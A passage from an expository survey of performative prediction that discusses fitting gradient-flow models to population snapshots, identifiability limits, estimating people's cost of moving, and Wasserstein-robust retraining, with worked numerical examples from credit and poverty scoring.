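It helps more with an ocean vortex in the Gulf of Mexico, where a gradient flow is the wrong model because the water keeps circulating. For times between snapshots of a small vortex, Double-Stitch with a fixed potential had an error of 0.065, compared with 4.75 for stitching. But forecasts for a larger vortex, starting from the first snapshot, depended heavily on the training settings. Stitching with a fixed potential had an error of 0.149 under one set of settings and 14.4 under another, while Double-Stitch had 1.84. A lender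 choosing a predictor needs forecasts, so this instability matters more to the lender than small differences in error between snapshots.

A lender that fits acceleration should also include its own changing predictor. In the linear example with opposed objectives and b = 0.03, people have no inertia. But if we eliminate x from the two equations, the population's mean follows

d²m/dt² = −0.05 dm/dt − 0.0013(m − 12/13),

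which is the motion of a weight on a spring with friction. Fitted to snapshots alone, Double-Stitch could match this mean perfectly by giving the population an inertia that really comes from the lender's retraining. The forecast would then fail as soon as the lender stopped retraining. A potential that changes with time has the same weakness, since it can absorb past changes in the predictor without showing what caused them.

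### What snapshots leave undetermined

A steady state doesn't show how fast a population moves. In the poverty-score example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 with the same reference leaves the resting distribution unchanged, but the population returns to it ten times as fast and responds to a predictor a tenth as much.

This ambiguity disappears when the distribution changes over time. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* that if people don't interact, the full history of the distribution determines both the force and the noise if and only if the population is not in equilibrium. If two models with different noise produced the same history, subtracting their Fokker–Planck equations would give the equation of a third process, whose noise is the difference between theirs and for which every observed distribution is a steady state.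 Such a process has at most one steady state, so the distribution can't have changed.

Guan and colleagues also showed that three distinct snapshots at random times are almost surely enough to identify the right model from any countable list, such as all the models a computer can store. The result assumes that we know each distribution exactly, and it doesn't bound the error from finite samples, which can make very different models look alike.

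Interaction brings back some of the ambiguity. Suppose the mean score is at rest at 54 and only the spread is changing. A reference pull of 0.01 with attraction of 0.01 then moves everyone exactly as a reference pull of 0.02 without attraction does, so the lender can't distinguish the two cases, however many snapshots it has. But a new predictor with a pull of 0.06 would lower the mean by 6 points in the first case and by 3 in the second. To tell them apart, the lender needs data from a period when the mean is moving.

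Data collected under one predictor also cannot show how the potential depends on x. If x = 1 throughout, the costs 0.03xz and 0.03x²z are identical, but at x = 2 the second has twice the gradient in z. The lender must therefore observe people under several predictors. Even then, an economic change that coincides with a new predictor could be mistaken for a response to it.

Changes in who applies cause a similar problem. If rejected applicants stop applying, the distribution of applicants shifts even though no one's features have changed, and a model without entry or exit would fit a force to the shift. Heinonen and colleagues warn that people could mistake potentials fitted to social data for causal explanations, and advise checking the gradient-flow assumption against knowledge of the field first.

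### Estimating the cost of moving

One can also estimate only where people end up, and not the path they take. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, use the best-response model of strategic classification, with a known benefit B(z′, x) and an unknown cost c(z, z′). A finite number of predictors isn't enough to identify a completely general cost, because each predictor gives the slope of the cost only at the one point where a given person ends up.

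They therefore restrict the cost to a Bregman divergence,

c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(z′ − z),

where φ is a strictly convex function. Squared distance is one example. Estimating the cost now means estimating a function of one person's features instead of two. At a best response,

∇φ(z′) − ∇B(z′, x) = ∇φ(z).

So if we compute the left side for everyone after deployment and the right side for everyone before, the two sets of values must have the same distribution. We can compare them without knowing who moved where. The method looks for the φ that brings these distributions closest together in Wasserstein-2 distance, across all the predictors the lender has tried. It alternates between computing an average of the distributions and updating φ.

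In the poverty-score example without interaction, let B = −0.06z and φ = qz²/2. The condition gives z′ = z − 0.06/q, so a fall in the mean from 54 to 48 implies q = 0.01. If the researcher wrongly sets the benefit to −0.12z, the estimate of q doubles but the predicted shift is still 6 points. Bracale and colleagues report more generally that their method can estimate people's response correctly even when the assumed benefit, and therefore the estimated cost, is wrong. They also prove a convergence rate for the estimate and test the method on credit-scoring data.

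They show why the cost matters with a linear regression. A simple case has one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, a true weight of 1, and people who shift the feature by x/M without changing the outcome. The performative risk, apart from unavoidable noise, is

(x − 1)² + (x²/M)².

A learner that assumes M = 1 chooses the weight x ≈ 0.59. If M is actually 0.1, so that moving is ten times as easy, this weight has a risk of about 12.3. Ignoring the feature gives a risk of 1, and the best weight, about 0.16, gives 0.77. A learner that anticipates people's responses using the wrong M can therefore do much worse than one that ignores the feature.

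In the poverty-score example, this model and the gradient flow predict the same final scores for every linear reward, so comparing snapshots from before and after a deployment can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires snapshots taken during the transition, records of individuals, or a curved reward. With a steep logistic cutoff, for example, only best responses leave a gap in the score distribution.

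### Protecting the learner against errors in the data

Even without forecasting anyone's response, a learner has to retrain on a limited and possibly noisy sample. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, have it prepare for the worst population near that sample. For each data point z, the learner finds the z′ that maximizes

ℓ(z′; x) − ν‖z′ − z‖²,

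then retrains on the altered points, deploys the new model, and collects new data. A smaller ν allows larger alterations and so gives more protection. The calculation is the same as the best response of a population that wants the learner's loss to be high and pays a quadratic moving cost. In effect, the learner trains against an imaginary strategic population on top of the real one.

That imaginary population also reacts to x, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. Wang and colleagues let ν vary with x, but for a constant ν their condition for repeated risk minimization simplifies to

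(β/γ)(2νε + β)/(2ν − Λ) < 1,

where Λ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in z and 2ν must exceed Λ. As ν grows, this approaches the ordinary condition εβ/γ < 1. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and Λ = 0, ordinary retraining converges with a factor of 0.5. The robust version has a factor of 0.5 + 1/(2ν), so the theorem requires ν > 1. If the learner instead takes sufficiently small gradient steps, their other theorem guarantees convergence in this example for every positive ν.

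The experiments use the same credit data and simulated response, z − εx, as Perdomo and colleagues. Robust retraining converged within 20 rounds for every ε tested from 1 to 100. Fixed-size gradient steps were slower, and at ε = 100 the parameters began to oscillate. Wang and colleagues trained robust classifiers on perturbed data. After deployment, these were consistently more accurate than ordinary classifiers when people responded, but less accurate when they didn't.

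This protection covers errors in the population the learner has just sampled, under the predictor it has just deployed. The learner can't infer from it how another predictor would change the population, so the method searches for a stable point rather than the ordinary performative optimum.

### Choosing a predictor with a fitted flow

To reach the optimum, the learner needs an accurate estimate of how the settled population changes with x. In the linear example with opposed objectives, the true sensitivity is 3. A learner that estimates 1.5 ends up at the stable point, where its loss is 0.0181 instead of the optimal 0.0164. If it estimates 4.5, it chooses x = 0.13 and its loss is 0.0167. In this example, overestimating people's response therefore raises the loss much less than underestimating it by the same amount.

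None of these works has used a fitted flow to choose a predictor for a real population and then checked the result. The cells and the ocean don't respond to a predictor, the credit applicants in Wang and colleagues' study follow a formula, and Bracale and colleagues estimate a single response instead of a flow. Conger and colleagues fitted the Colombian scores under only one cutoff. A direct test would be to fit the flow under at least two predictors, forecast the population's path under a third, then deploy the third and compare the population's actual path with the forecast.
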